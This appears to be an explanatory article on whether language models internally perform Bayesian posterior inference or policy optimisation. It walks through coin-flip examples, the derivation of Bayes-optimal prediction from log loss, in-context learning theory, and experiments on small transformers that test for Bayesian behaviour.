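# Do language models perform posterior sampling or policy optimisation internally?

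## What would it mean for a language model to sample from a posterior or optimise a policy?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers first train it only to make these predictions, using a very large body of writing. Yet the trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

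Researchers have offered two main accounts of what a language model does internally when it responds to a prompt. In the first, called posterior sampling and drawn from statistics, the network represents a range of hypotheses about what produced the text, reweights them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and predicts accordingly. In the second, called policy optimisation and drawn from reinforcement learning (the study of learning from rewards), the network improves its own behaviour while processing the prompt, roughly as a training algorithm would. Both terms have exact meanings in their home fields, but defining what they could mean for a transformer takes some care.

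### From text to probabilities

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The network, nearly always a transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

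Attention gives each position a set of weights over only itself and earlier positions, then takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example by hand. For the context "refund order please", the last position puts weights of 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251 on the three words, so its resulting vector carries information about all three.

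Layers add their results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, as reading from the streams at positions up to the current one and writing to the current stream. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) states that in a transformer with no feed-forward parts, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads have written. The residual stream is therefore the natural place to look for any running estimate a network might keep.

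After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

Pretraining, the first training stage, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average penalty. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that this penalty, called log loss, is a strictly proper scoring rule. This means the expected penalty is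 lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, describe in-context learning as the ability to generalise from a few examples in the prompt. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, set up a clean version of it by training transformers on many sequences, each from a source with freshly drawn parameters. The model can learn from training only what the sequences have in common, which is the family of sources and how often each kind occurs. It has to get anything specific to a new sequence from that sequence, during the forward pass, with its weights fixed. A sequence's latent task is the unobserved source that generated it.

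### One coin, 32 flips

Suppose the latent task is the bias of a coin, θ, the probability that a flip gives a one. Before any flips, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This flat starting distribution is the prior. Statisticians write it as Beta(1,1), a member of the beta family of distributions, which is convenient for coins.

Now the coin gives 5 ones and 27 zeros. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior plausibility of each θ by the probability of the data under that θ, which is proportional to θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷, then rescales the products so that they total one. The result is the posterior, here Beta(6,28), which is a curve over all values of θ. It is centred near 0.18 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a bias of 0.12 is still plausible but a bias of 0.5 is hardly plausible.

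To predict the next flip, a Bayesian averages over the curve:

$$P(\text{next is one} \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \theta \; p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \, d\theta = \frac{6}{34} \approx 0.18$$

This single number is the posterior predictive. In general, it equals (ones + 1)/(flips + 2). The flat prior has the same effect as seeing an extra one and an extra zero, so the answer is slightly above the raw frequency of 5/32, or about 0.16.

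The averaging is easier to see with fewer hypotheses. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), one of two rules generates a string of As and Bs. The first produces A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and both are equally likely at the start. One A raises the first rule's posterior probability to 0.8. The probability of another A is then the weighted average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which differs from the probability under either rule. After more symbols, the posterior depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, not on their order.

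A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Under de Finetti's theorem, which *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) reviews, any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one made by drawing a hidden parameter once and then generating every item independently given that parameter. A predictor whose predictions are exchangeable therefore behaves as though it had a hidden parameter with a prior, even if nobody built one in. But the theorem covers a transformer only when its own predictions, chained one token after another, form an exchangeable sequence, a condition that *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) spells out. Coin flips in a prompt might meet this condition, but ordinary prose doesn't, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are not equally common.

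In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the posterior is over the latent task. The network's weights are fixed numbers, and the paper explicitly rejects the claim of uncertainty over them that people sometimes read into "the network is Bayesian".

### Sampling, acting and optimising

Posterior sampling uses a random draw from the posterior instead of its average. Someone who samples from Beta(6,28) might draw 0.12 and then treat the coin's bias as exactly 0.12. Averaged over many draws, the chance of a one on the next flip is still 6/34, so sampling differs from averaging only in how the outcomes of several flips depend on one another.

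Thompson sampling uses posterior sampling to make decisions. It draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three slot machines. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 plays, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. A greedy player always picks the first machine. A Thompson sampler draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its posterior and plays the machine with the highest draw. It picks the first machine about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. It picks the third more often than the second because so little is known about the third machine's payout rate. These percentages are also the probabilities that each machine is the best one.

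Thompson sampling draws a plausible success *rate*, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of confusing this with drawing a plausible *outcome*. The mistake is easy to make when discussing language models. A token sampled from a model's predicted distribution is an outcome, so a model that prints "1" with probability 0.18 after the 32 flips has not picked a hypothesis about the coin by doing so.

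In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and the value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on under a given policy. Policy optimisation means changing a policy so that its expected reward rises.

Under these definitions every language model has a policy, because it assigns probabilities to tokens and a token is an action. The claim that the network *optimises* its policy goes further. With fixed weights, only the activations, the vectors passing through the layers, can change. The claim must therefore be that a prompt containing actions and their rewards sets off a computation that shifts the next action towards higher reward, by something like the steps of a learning algorithm. A trained network that runs its own optimisation process is called a mesa-optimiser.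 Another explanation is always possible, because pretraining might have included many records of people getting better at things, and the network might simply continue the pattern.

### Where the chance comes in

A forward pass has no random step, so the phrase "the model samples internally" is awkward. Hydari and Iqbal go through the operations one by one (matrix products, weighted sums, softmax) and conclude that the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions give the same probabilities every time. Some networks use deliberate randomness during training, but developers normally switch it off afterwards. The probabilities can vary slightly in commercial services, but this comes from rounding differences between batches of users' requests and is unrelated to hypotheses about the prompt.

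Separate software, called the decoder, adds randomness afterwards. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Then it takes a pseudo-random number and outputs the token whose segment contains it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart, and observes that the dart carries no information about language. A decoder can also skip the random number and always output the most probable token.

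"Samples from a posterior" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the network's probabilities equal the posterior predictive, and the decoder draws an outcome from them. The only Bayesian computation is then averaging. *TabMosaic* (2026) describes in-context learning this way, with the model averaging over the latent task instead of inferring it explicitly.

On a stronger reading, a model samples a hypothesis over the course of a longer output. Each sampled token joins the context for the next forward pass, so an early random choice can commit the rest of the output to one hypothesis. If a model happens to write "this coin strongly favours zero", its later predictions depend on that sentence too. This sampling happens in the text rather than inside a single forward pass.

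On the strictest reading, the network picks one hypothesis within a forward pass and predicts from that alone. Since the pass is deterministic, the same prompt would always give the same hypothesis. The choice could look random only across different prompts, where it would depend on incidental details of wording. This is conceivable, but it would noticeably change the model's predictions. In the puzzle with As and Bs, the predicted probability after one A would be 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 0.68.

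### Three strengths of claim

Someone who asserts that a network performs Bayesian inference, or policy optimisation, might be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the outputs match. To test it, researchers need a task whose correct answer they can calculate, and they must compare entire probability distributions. Agarwal and colleagues mostly compare entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, but they acknowledge that different distributions can share the same entropy. For example, a coin with bias 0.2 and a coin with bias 0.8 are equally uncertain but give opposite predictions. So they also check the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Even a perfect match doesn't show how the network computes its outputs. The rule (ones + 1)/(flips + 2) needs only counting and one division,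 and a network could apply it without representing the posterior curve anywhere.

A stronger claim is that the internal representations match. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity, such as the Bayesian posterior, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain that information, but later parts of the network may not use it.

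The strongest claim is that the representations cause the model's output. To test this, researchers alter the internal quantity directly and check whether the output changes as Bayes' rule would require. They also need a control, such as a random alteration of equal size, because damaging a network in any way may change its answer.

Language models sometimes have information that they don't use. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model from 2024. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price are hidden, then sees which flight the user wanted. One version was unmodified. The group that built the task had trained another on the recommendations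 of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and a third on the flights that users preferred.

On these measures, the two trained versions differed only in degree. The Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the answer-trained version 69%, while the unmodified model stayed near the one-in-three chance level. Probes found Bayesian beliefs in the middle layers of both trained versions but not in the unmodified model. These beliefs were closer to the correct posterior in the Bayes-trained version (a KL divergence of 0.35, against 0.45).

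Tsvilodub and colleagues then injected beliefs into each version. To do this, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations that indicated a particular preference, and blended the result into the residual stream across eight layers and about thirty token positions. They scored each version on whether its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 and the answer-trained version scored 0.52, which is close to chance. The answer-trained version's recommendations therefore hardly depended on beliefs that a probe could read from its activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In the upper layers of the Bayes-trained version, a probe could still read the belief, but injecting a new one no longer had any effect.

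That is good evidence that a successful probe proves little about whether the network uses the decoded information. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes, since the edit was coarse and changes at a single layer and position had no effect. Beyond causal use, Tsvilodub and colleagues also require the network to turn its beliefs into choices as the theory prescribes. When they fed the Bayes-trained version's decoded beliefs into the explicit formula for the best flight, agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so most of the remaining error is in the beliefs themselves. They still don't call the model a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

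Tests at all three strengths are easier to run on very small networks. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran them on transformers with 4,051 parameters and noted that earlier studies of belief representations had not always included the causal checks.

### Which model, and which kind of answer

Results about a model may not hold after further training. Pretraining uses log loss, which pushes the model towards accurate token probabilities. Developers of chat models usually then add a stage that scores whole responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage is policy optimisation in the textbook sense, but the training algorithm performs it from outside the network, so its success is no evidence that the network does anything similar within a forward pass.

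Training on rewards also distorts the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ explains that it concentrates the distribution on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy, which leaves the model overconfident. If a chat model puts 0.97 on "zero" after the 32 flips, where the Bayesian figure is 0.82, the pretrained model might still have had the update right. The flight experiment instead used supervised training on a Bayesian's answers. Its successes came from that training, since the unmodified model failed every test. The experiment shows that such training can install usable beliefs in a network of this size, but it doesn't support the idea that pretraining had already done so.

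Finally, a model can express a probability either in its written answer or through the probability it assigns to the next token. If a capable model is told that a coin gave 5 ones in 32 flips and is asked for the probability of another one under a uniform prior, it can explicitly calculate 6/34 by writing out the formula. If it is given only the string of zeros and ones, the probability it assigns to "1" as the next token is an implicit update. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a probability written as text as "a separate observable channel" from the token probabilities, and the two can disagree. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between them, with the written probabilities less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

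Experimenters can pose the same coin problem as text to continue or as a question to answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) does both. One prompt ends at "Next outcome:", so experimenters can read the next token's probabilities directly, and another asks for the chance of heads as a whole-number percentage. *BayesBench* (2026) asks the model to predict the next flip and takes the probability on "heads" as the model's running estimate of the coin's bias.

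The implicit figure is better evidence for claims about what happens inside a forward pass. A model writes out a solution over many passes, and each line of working becomes input to the next, so a correct final answer may depend more on the written arithmetic than on any posterior in the residual stream.

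## Why should next-token training produce Bayesian prediction?

There is a short mathematical argument that minimising the pretraining penalty should produce Bayesian predictions, even though the penalty isn't defined in terms of hypotheses or Bayes' rule. Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, but researchers disagree about how much it implies about real networks, especially on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

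### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose someone builds a training set of coin-flip sequences. For each sequence, they draw a bias θ at random between 0 and 1, flip a coin with that bias many times, and record the results but not θ.

If we select every training sequence that begins with one particular string of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the biases of the coins that produced them follow the posterior, Beta(6,28), rather than the distribution of all the coins. This is because some coins are more likely than others to produce that string, and a coin with bias 0.9 would hardly ever do so. If there are enough such sequences, the next flip is a one in about 6/34 of them. A network can learn that frequency from the flips alone, and it is also the Bayesian prediction.

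Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a report from DeepMind, call data of this kind "Bayes-filtered" and give the general derivation. Let P(θ) be the prior probability of a latent task and P(x|θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. If a model gives x the probability q(x), its expected log loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log q(x)] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log q(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

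The model never sees θ, so q(x) doesn't depend on it, and the sum over tasks collapses into P(x). This is the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by the prior. The right-hand side then splits in two:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log q(x) \;=\; H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, is the same for every model. The second, the KL divergence, is smallest when q equals P. The mixture therefore has the lowest expected loss.

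A mixture sounds like a fixed average that ignores the evidence, but it adapts as soon as it has to predict one token at a time. Dividing its probability for the first t tokens by its probability for the first t−1 gives

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The weights on the tasks have changed from prior to posterior probabilities, which follows from the definition of conditional probability alone.

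This predictor loses little by not knowing the task. The mixture includes the true task with weight P(θ), so it gives every sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that the true task gives it. The extra penalty over the whole sequence is therefore at most log(1/P(θ)). For a task with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, that is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

### What has to hold

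*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) restates the result for transformers under the idealised conditions of sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. A real transformer only approximates the ideal predictor, and how closely it does so also depends on the number of distinct training tasks and the length of training. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption".

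Limited capacity is a minor concern when predicting coin flips, because their order doesn't matter. After 32 flips, a predictor only has to distinguish 33 possible counts of ones, rather than about 4.3 billion possible strings. Without a regularity like this, the number of histories a predictor must treat separately can grow exponentially with their length.

Ortega and colleagues looked for the counts inside a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained the network, which had 20 memory cells, on sequences of 10 coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the theoretical one, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. The plot is suggestive, but it isn't a causal test. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues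 (2020) followed up with prediction and slot-machine tasks. They found that the trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other's internal states.

The derivation also requires test prompts to resemble the training data. If an input never occurred in training, as is true of any sequence longer than the training sequences, the prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise.

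A more basic gap is that web text also isn't generated by drawing tasks from a prior. Ortega and colleagues argue that the same conditions can arise without design. A predictor with finite memory that reads one endless stream must keep returning to some memory state. Each return starts a new segment, and the source's condition at that moment serves as the segment's latent task. They add that what such a system learns is hard to control. The argument is abstract and doesn't identify what the latent task would be in a page of English.

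### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the latent task is whatever keeps a document coherent. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and its next sentence tends to follow a similar pattern. A model that infers that the text is a biography will predict the later sentences better. Low loss on long documents therefore requires inferring the latent task, which is not specified by any single token.

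Their formal version uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a set of unobserved states, with fixed probabilities for each move, and emits a token from each state it visits. In the theory, each document has a concept θ, drawn from a prior, which sets the probabilities of the moves. Running the model with those probabilities generates the document. The training data therefore comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the derivation above applies to it.

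A good prompt can be very improbable under the training distribution. For example, "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was" is a good prompt, but no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems about posteriors converging on the truth don't cover this case, because they usually assume that the data comes from the model's own distribution or that the observations are independent.

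Xie and colleagues handle the mismatch by comparing how well each concept explains the prompt. After n examples, the weight on a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is proportional to

$$\exp\big(n\,r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

If r_n settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. Each example pushes r_n down through the tokens inside it, which fit θ* better than θ. The unnatural joins between examples can push it back up, but only by a bounded amount per example. Hence the theorem's condition, called distinguishability:

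$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up the evidence from the k tokens of one example. The right side bounds how much starting each example afresh and the separators between examples can distort that evidence. When the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples goes to infinity. Longer examples help because the left side grows with k and the right side doesn't. If some concepts are too similar to tell apart, the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

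The theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among the training concepts. It also covers only the most probable answer, not the probabilities of all the possible answers.

To see whether trained networks do anything similar, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained GPT-2-style transformers (OpenAI's 2019 design) and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning disappeared when they trained on a single concept or on random transitions, which contain every pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts. It also failed on prompts from concepts that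 weren't in the training data. A Bayesian predictor restricted to the five training concepts would have the same trouble, so this failure supports the theory.

Some of the results don't fit as well. On the version with a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 85%. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but was much more accurate, at 96%. If low loss alone produced in-context learning, the transformer should have been more accurate. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An exact Bayesian predictor might also show some effect of order here, since neighbouring examples are linked under a hidden Markov model, but the experiments report accuracy, not distance from the exact posterior.

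### The Bayes gap

A real model falls short of the ideal predictor by some amount, and Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate that shortfall from error that no model could avoid. Their setting is regression. A prompt lists pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from a hidden function, the model predicts the function's value at a new input, and the penalty is the squared error. They show that

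$$\text{in-context risk} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance measures how uncertain even a perfect Bayesian would be after seeing the prompt.

After 5 ones in 32 flips of the coin, the posterior mean of the bias is 6/34 and the posterior variance is about 0.0042. A model that answers with the raw frequency, 5/32, differs from the posterior mean by about 0.02, which adds a Bayes gap of about 0.02², or 0.0004. More pretraining could remove this gap, but only more flips could reduce the posterior variance.

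The title of the paper promises more than this identity delivers. The identity holds for any bounded predictor, including one that answers zero to everything, which would simply have a large Bayes gap. To claim that in-context learning is Bayesian, one has to show that the gap is small, and Wakayama and Suzuki prove this only for a simplified network they call a uniform-attention transformer. It gives every example in the prompt equal weight, so attention becomes plain averaging. For that network, with N training prompts of p examples each, they bound the expected gap (up to logarithmic factors) by

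$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac1N$$

where m is the number of features that the network computes, d is the dimension of one input–output pair, and α describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the prompt. More features make a better approximation possible but require more data to fit. Ordinary attention chooses its weights according to the prompt, and the proof doesn't extend to it.

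The results on posterior variance don't depend on the architecture. If the hidden function comes from one of finitely many families, such as linear and curved functions, and the data separates the families well enough, uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. When a GPT-2 architecture was trained on two such families, about three examples were often enough to identify the family. The network's error closely followed the exact Bayesian curve, and the Bayes gap generally shrank as N or p increased.

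Wakayama and Suzuki also bound how much the Bayes gap can change when the test inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs. The bound grows with the distance between the two distributions, and actual networks can perform much worse after such a shift. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a transformer trained on a classification task whose optimal solution is a likelihood ratio, which Bayesian updates also use. When the size of a random shift in the data increased from 3, its training value, to 9, accuracy dropped from about 78% to 64%, and the correlation between the network's scores and the true log-likelihood ratio dropped from 0.86 to 0.57. The network seems to have learned an approximation to the optimal rule that works near its training data.

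### Prompts that training almost never produces

Log loss is an average over the training distribution, so large errors in rare contexts barely change it, and this is a problem for the whole argument. If a type of context makes up one in a billion training positions, a model could do 10 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor on every one of them, and its average loss would rise by a hundred-millionth of a bit. The few-shot prompts in Xie's theory are also improbable under the training distribution.

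In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) proved that this worry applies in Xie's setting. They considered a mixture of hidden Markov models that learns in context. For any tolerance, however small, and sufficiently long prompts, there is another distribution whose KL divergence from the mixture is within that tolerance but which gives the wrong answer. So a near-perfect fit to the training data doesn't guarantee in-context learning. The proof shows only that such a distribution exists, not that training would find it. When networks do learn in context, part of the explanation must be that their architecture and training algorithm favour some solutions over others with nearly equal loss.

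In the same paper, Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this by training a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and an a never follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training string begins that way, but the model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's. The transformer completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, compared with 0% for an untrained network. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra penalty, one to encourage matching counts on these prompts and one to discourage them. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching differed widely, so the loss didn't determine this behaviour.

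*A Research Question*, an online note, considers how a Bayesian would predict an unfamiliar sequence. Every training sequence contains two symbols, A and B, with A appearing either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. In the test sequence, A appears half the time. After 55 As and 45 Bs, the odds in favour of the 2/3 source are 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000 to 1, so an exact Bayesian predicts A with a probability of almost 2/3. Its average loss is then about 0.085 bits per symbol higher than if it predicted one half. Equal weight on both sources would give exactly one half, but Bayes' rule moves the weight to whichever source better fits the symbols so far.

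Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*, tested small transformers on prompts that the training mixture doesn't describe and found them less prone than exact Bayesian inference to put all their weight on one component. They compare this to tempered Bayesian inference, which raises the likelihood to a power below one so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the 1,000-to-1 odds above would become 2 to 1, and the predicted probability of A would be 0.56, much closer to the truth.

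Tempering can also result from a network's architecture. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that estimate many hidden rates from counts. Their networks have no information about position, so the output depends on the proportions of different values in the input, not their number. If such a network were exactly right for 32 coin flips, it would treat 10 ones in 64 flips as if they were 5 in 32. It would use Beta(6,28) where the correct posterior is Beta(11,55), so each flip would count for about half as much as it should. Language models generally do have information about position, so this result doesn't automatically apply to them. Cannella and colleagues also show that the ideal Bayesian estimator can handle unfamiliar data almost as well as one that knows the test distribution, provided the training prior is broad enough to put some weight near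 every possible truth.

The second finding of Ujváry and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference. Their transformers generalised compositionally, combining familiar rules in unfamiliar ways, even on prompts where the posterior was undefined. This can happen with a string like "abaa", because if every source in the training mixture gives a prompt zero probability, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no version of Bayesian inference, however generalised, can explain this behaviour using only the training data. A companion abstract, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that it occurs because transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting the mixture. The experiments were small-scale, so we can infer little from them about how often large language models depart from Bayesian behaviour.

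Later work supports the finding about rules. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes models trained on chains of arithmetic-like operators in which one pair of operators never appeared together. The models worked out the missing combination and beat every baseline that relied on similarity to the training examples. But in the paper's second task, models could recover a missing entry in a rule only when training gave indirect evidence about it through later steps, so the training data can still carry information about something "never seen".

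*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) takes the opposing view. It argues that we should expect surprising generalisations on simple tasks from a model that approximates a posterior, because a posterior combines all the observed data. It also concedes that the posterior itself can be poor for unfamiliar prompts, and that networks don't approximate it equally well everywhere.

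Much of this disagreement is about which prior to attribute to the network. Ujváry and colleagues use the training mixture. Someone could instead assume a wider prior that includes "equal numbers of a and b, in any order", and then the completions of "abaa" would look Bayesian again. This is legitimate if the wider prior can be justified independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, one could find a suitable prior for almost any completion, and calling the network Bayesian would not help predict its response to the next unfamiliar prompt.

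## Do small transformers compute the correct posterior?

When experimenters design the data-generating process, they know which prior to attribute to the network because they choose the latent tasks and how often each occurs. They can then calculate the exact posterior at every position and compare it with the network's output. Most of these experiments use networks that are tiny by commercial standards and train them from scratch on the artificial data alone.

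### Wind tunnels

In December 2025, Agarwal and colleagues reported four such set-ups, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In the first, the latent task is a bijection, which pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. An exact Bayesian predictor assigns zero probability to outputs that have already appeared and equal probability to the rest. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, each with probability 1/3, so the entropy of the prediction is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

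The second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Every sequence comes from a new model and begins with a header that encodes that model's probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current hidden state, which keeps changing. The third task is linear regression with three unknown weights. The fourth, associative recall, presents 16 cue–target pairs and then repeats some of the cues, and the network has to supply their targets.

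Memorisation can't explain success on the first two tasks. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections of 20 items, and the generator draws a new one for every sequence, so a test bijection almost certainly didn't appear in training. The hidden Markov models have continuous probabilities, so they practically never repeat either.

A model can use a shortcut in the bijection task. Dividing the probability evenly among unused outputs gives the exact posterior predictive without representing any bijection, just as counting was enough for the coin. The hidden Markov task is a harder test because a simple tally of symbols can't replace the running calculation.

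Agarwal and colleagues report an overall error of 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, the average gap between the entropy of the network's predictions and the correct entropy. The individual results fall slightly outside that range. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on bijections, and one with 2.68 million was off by 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models. The KL divergences were also small, so the full predicted distributions nearly matched the correct ones.

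The second figure needs some care, because the same paper's comparison of architectures reports an error more than 600 times larger, 0.049 bits, for a transformer of almost identical size. The paper attributes the difference to task-specific tuning. It also describes the training target as the next symbol in one place and as the hidden state in another. If the labels were hidden states, training taught the network to output the posterior directly, which is more explicit supervision than next-token prediction.

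The network had trained on 20-step sequences, and its error grew to only 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A variant without attention in its top two layers was still accurate at 20 steps (0.0016 bits) but off by 1.79 bits at 50. A network can therefore be accurate at its training length while using a procedure that fails on longer sequences.

### Accumulating, transporting and retrieving

Agarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network. Mamba reads a sequence in order and compresses it into a running state, with updates that depend on the input. An LSTM does the same with a less flexible update. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes in the whole context at once, without attention or memory.

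| Architecture | Bijections: error in bits | Hidden Markov models: error in bits | Associative recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

To explain the pattern, they divide Bayesian inference into three operations. Accumulating means gathering evidence about something fixed, such as a bijection. Transporting means carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes. Retrieving means looking up an earlier item by its content. On this account, transformers can do all three, Mamba is weak at retrieving, LSTMs can only accumulate, and MLPs can do none of them.

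The division fits the table well, but it rests on one task per operation and one training recipe. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a different initialisation improves copying in Mamba, so the table shows what each architecture learned under this recipe, which may not be all it could learn.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

Each of the earlier wind tunnels uses only one kind of rule. A follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026), varies the kind of rule. Its generator first picks a class of rules and then a rule from that class. In one version, the rule on the numbers 0 to 15 is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds a constant and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary bijection.

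Suppose the first pair is 3→7. A rotation by 4 would produce it, but the pair is equally likely under both classes, so the odds stay even. Suppose the second pair is 9→13. A rotation by 4 always maps 9 to 13, while an arbitrary bijection that maps 3 to 7 has a 1 in 15 chance of doing so. The odds are now 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation, a probability of about 94%. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, to 210 to 1.

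A transformer with 2.8 million parameters followed these odds fairly closely. Its implied probability for the class was off by 0.04 on average, and its entropy by 0.12 bits. The researchers then gave the 16 numbers new random names in every sequence, with a header that listed the names in order. Renaming doesn't change the correct posterior, but the entropy error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters did only slightly better, at 1.17 bits.

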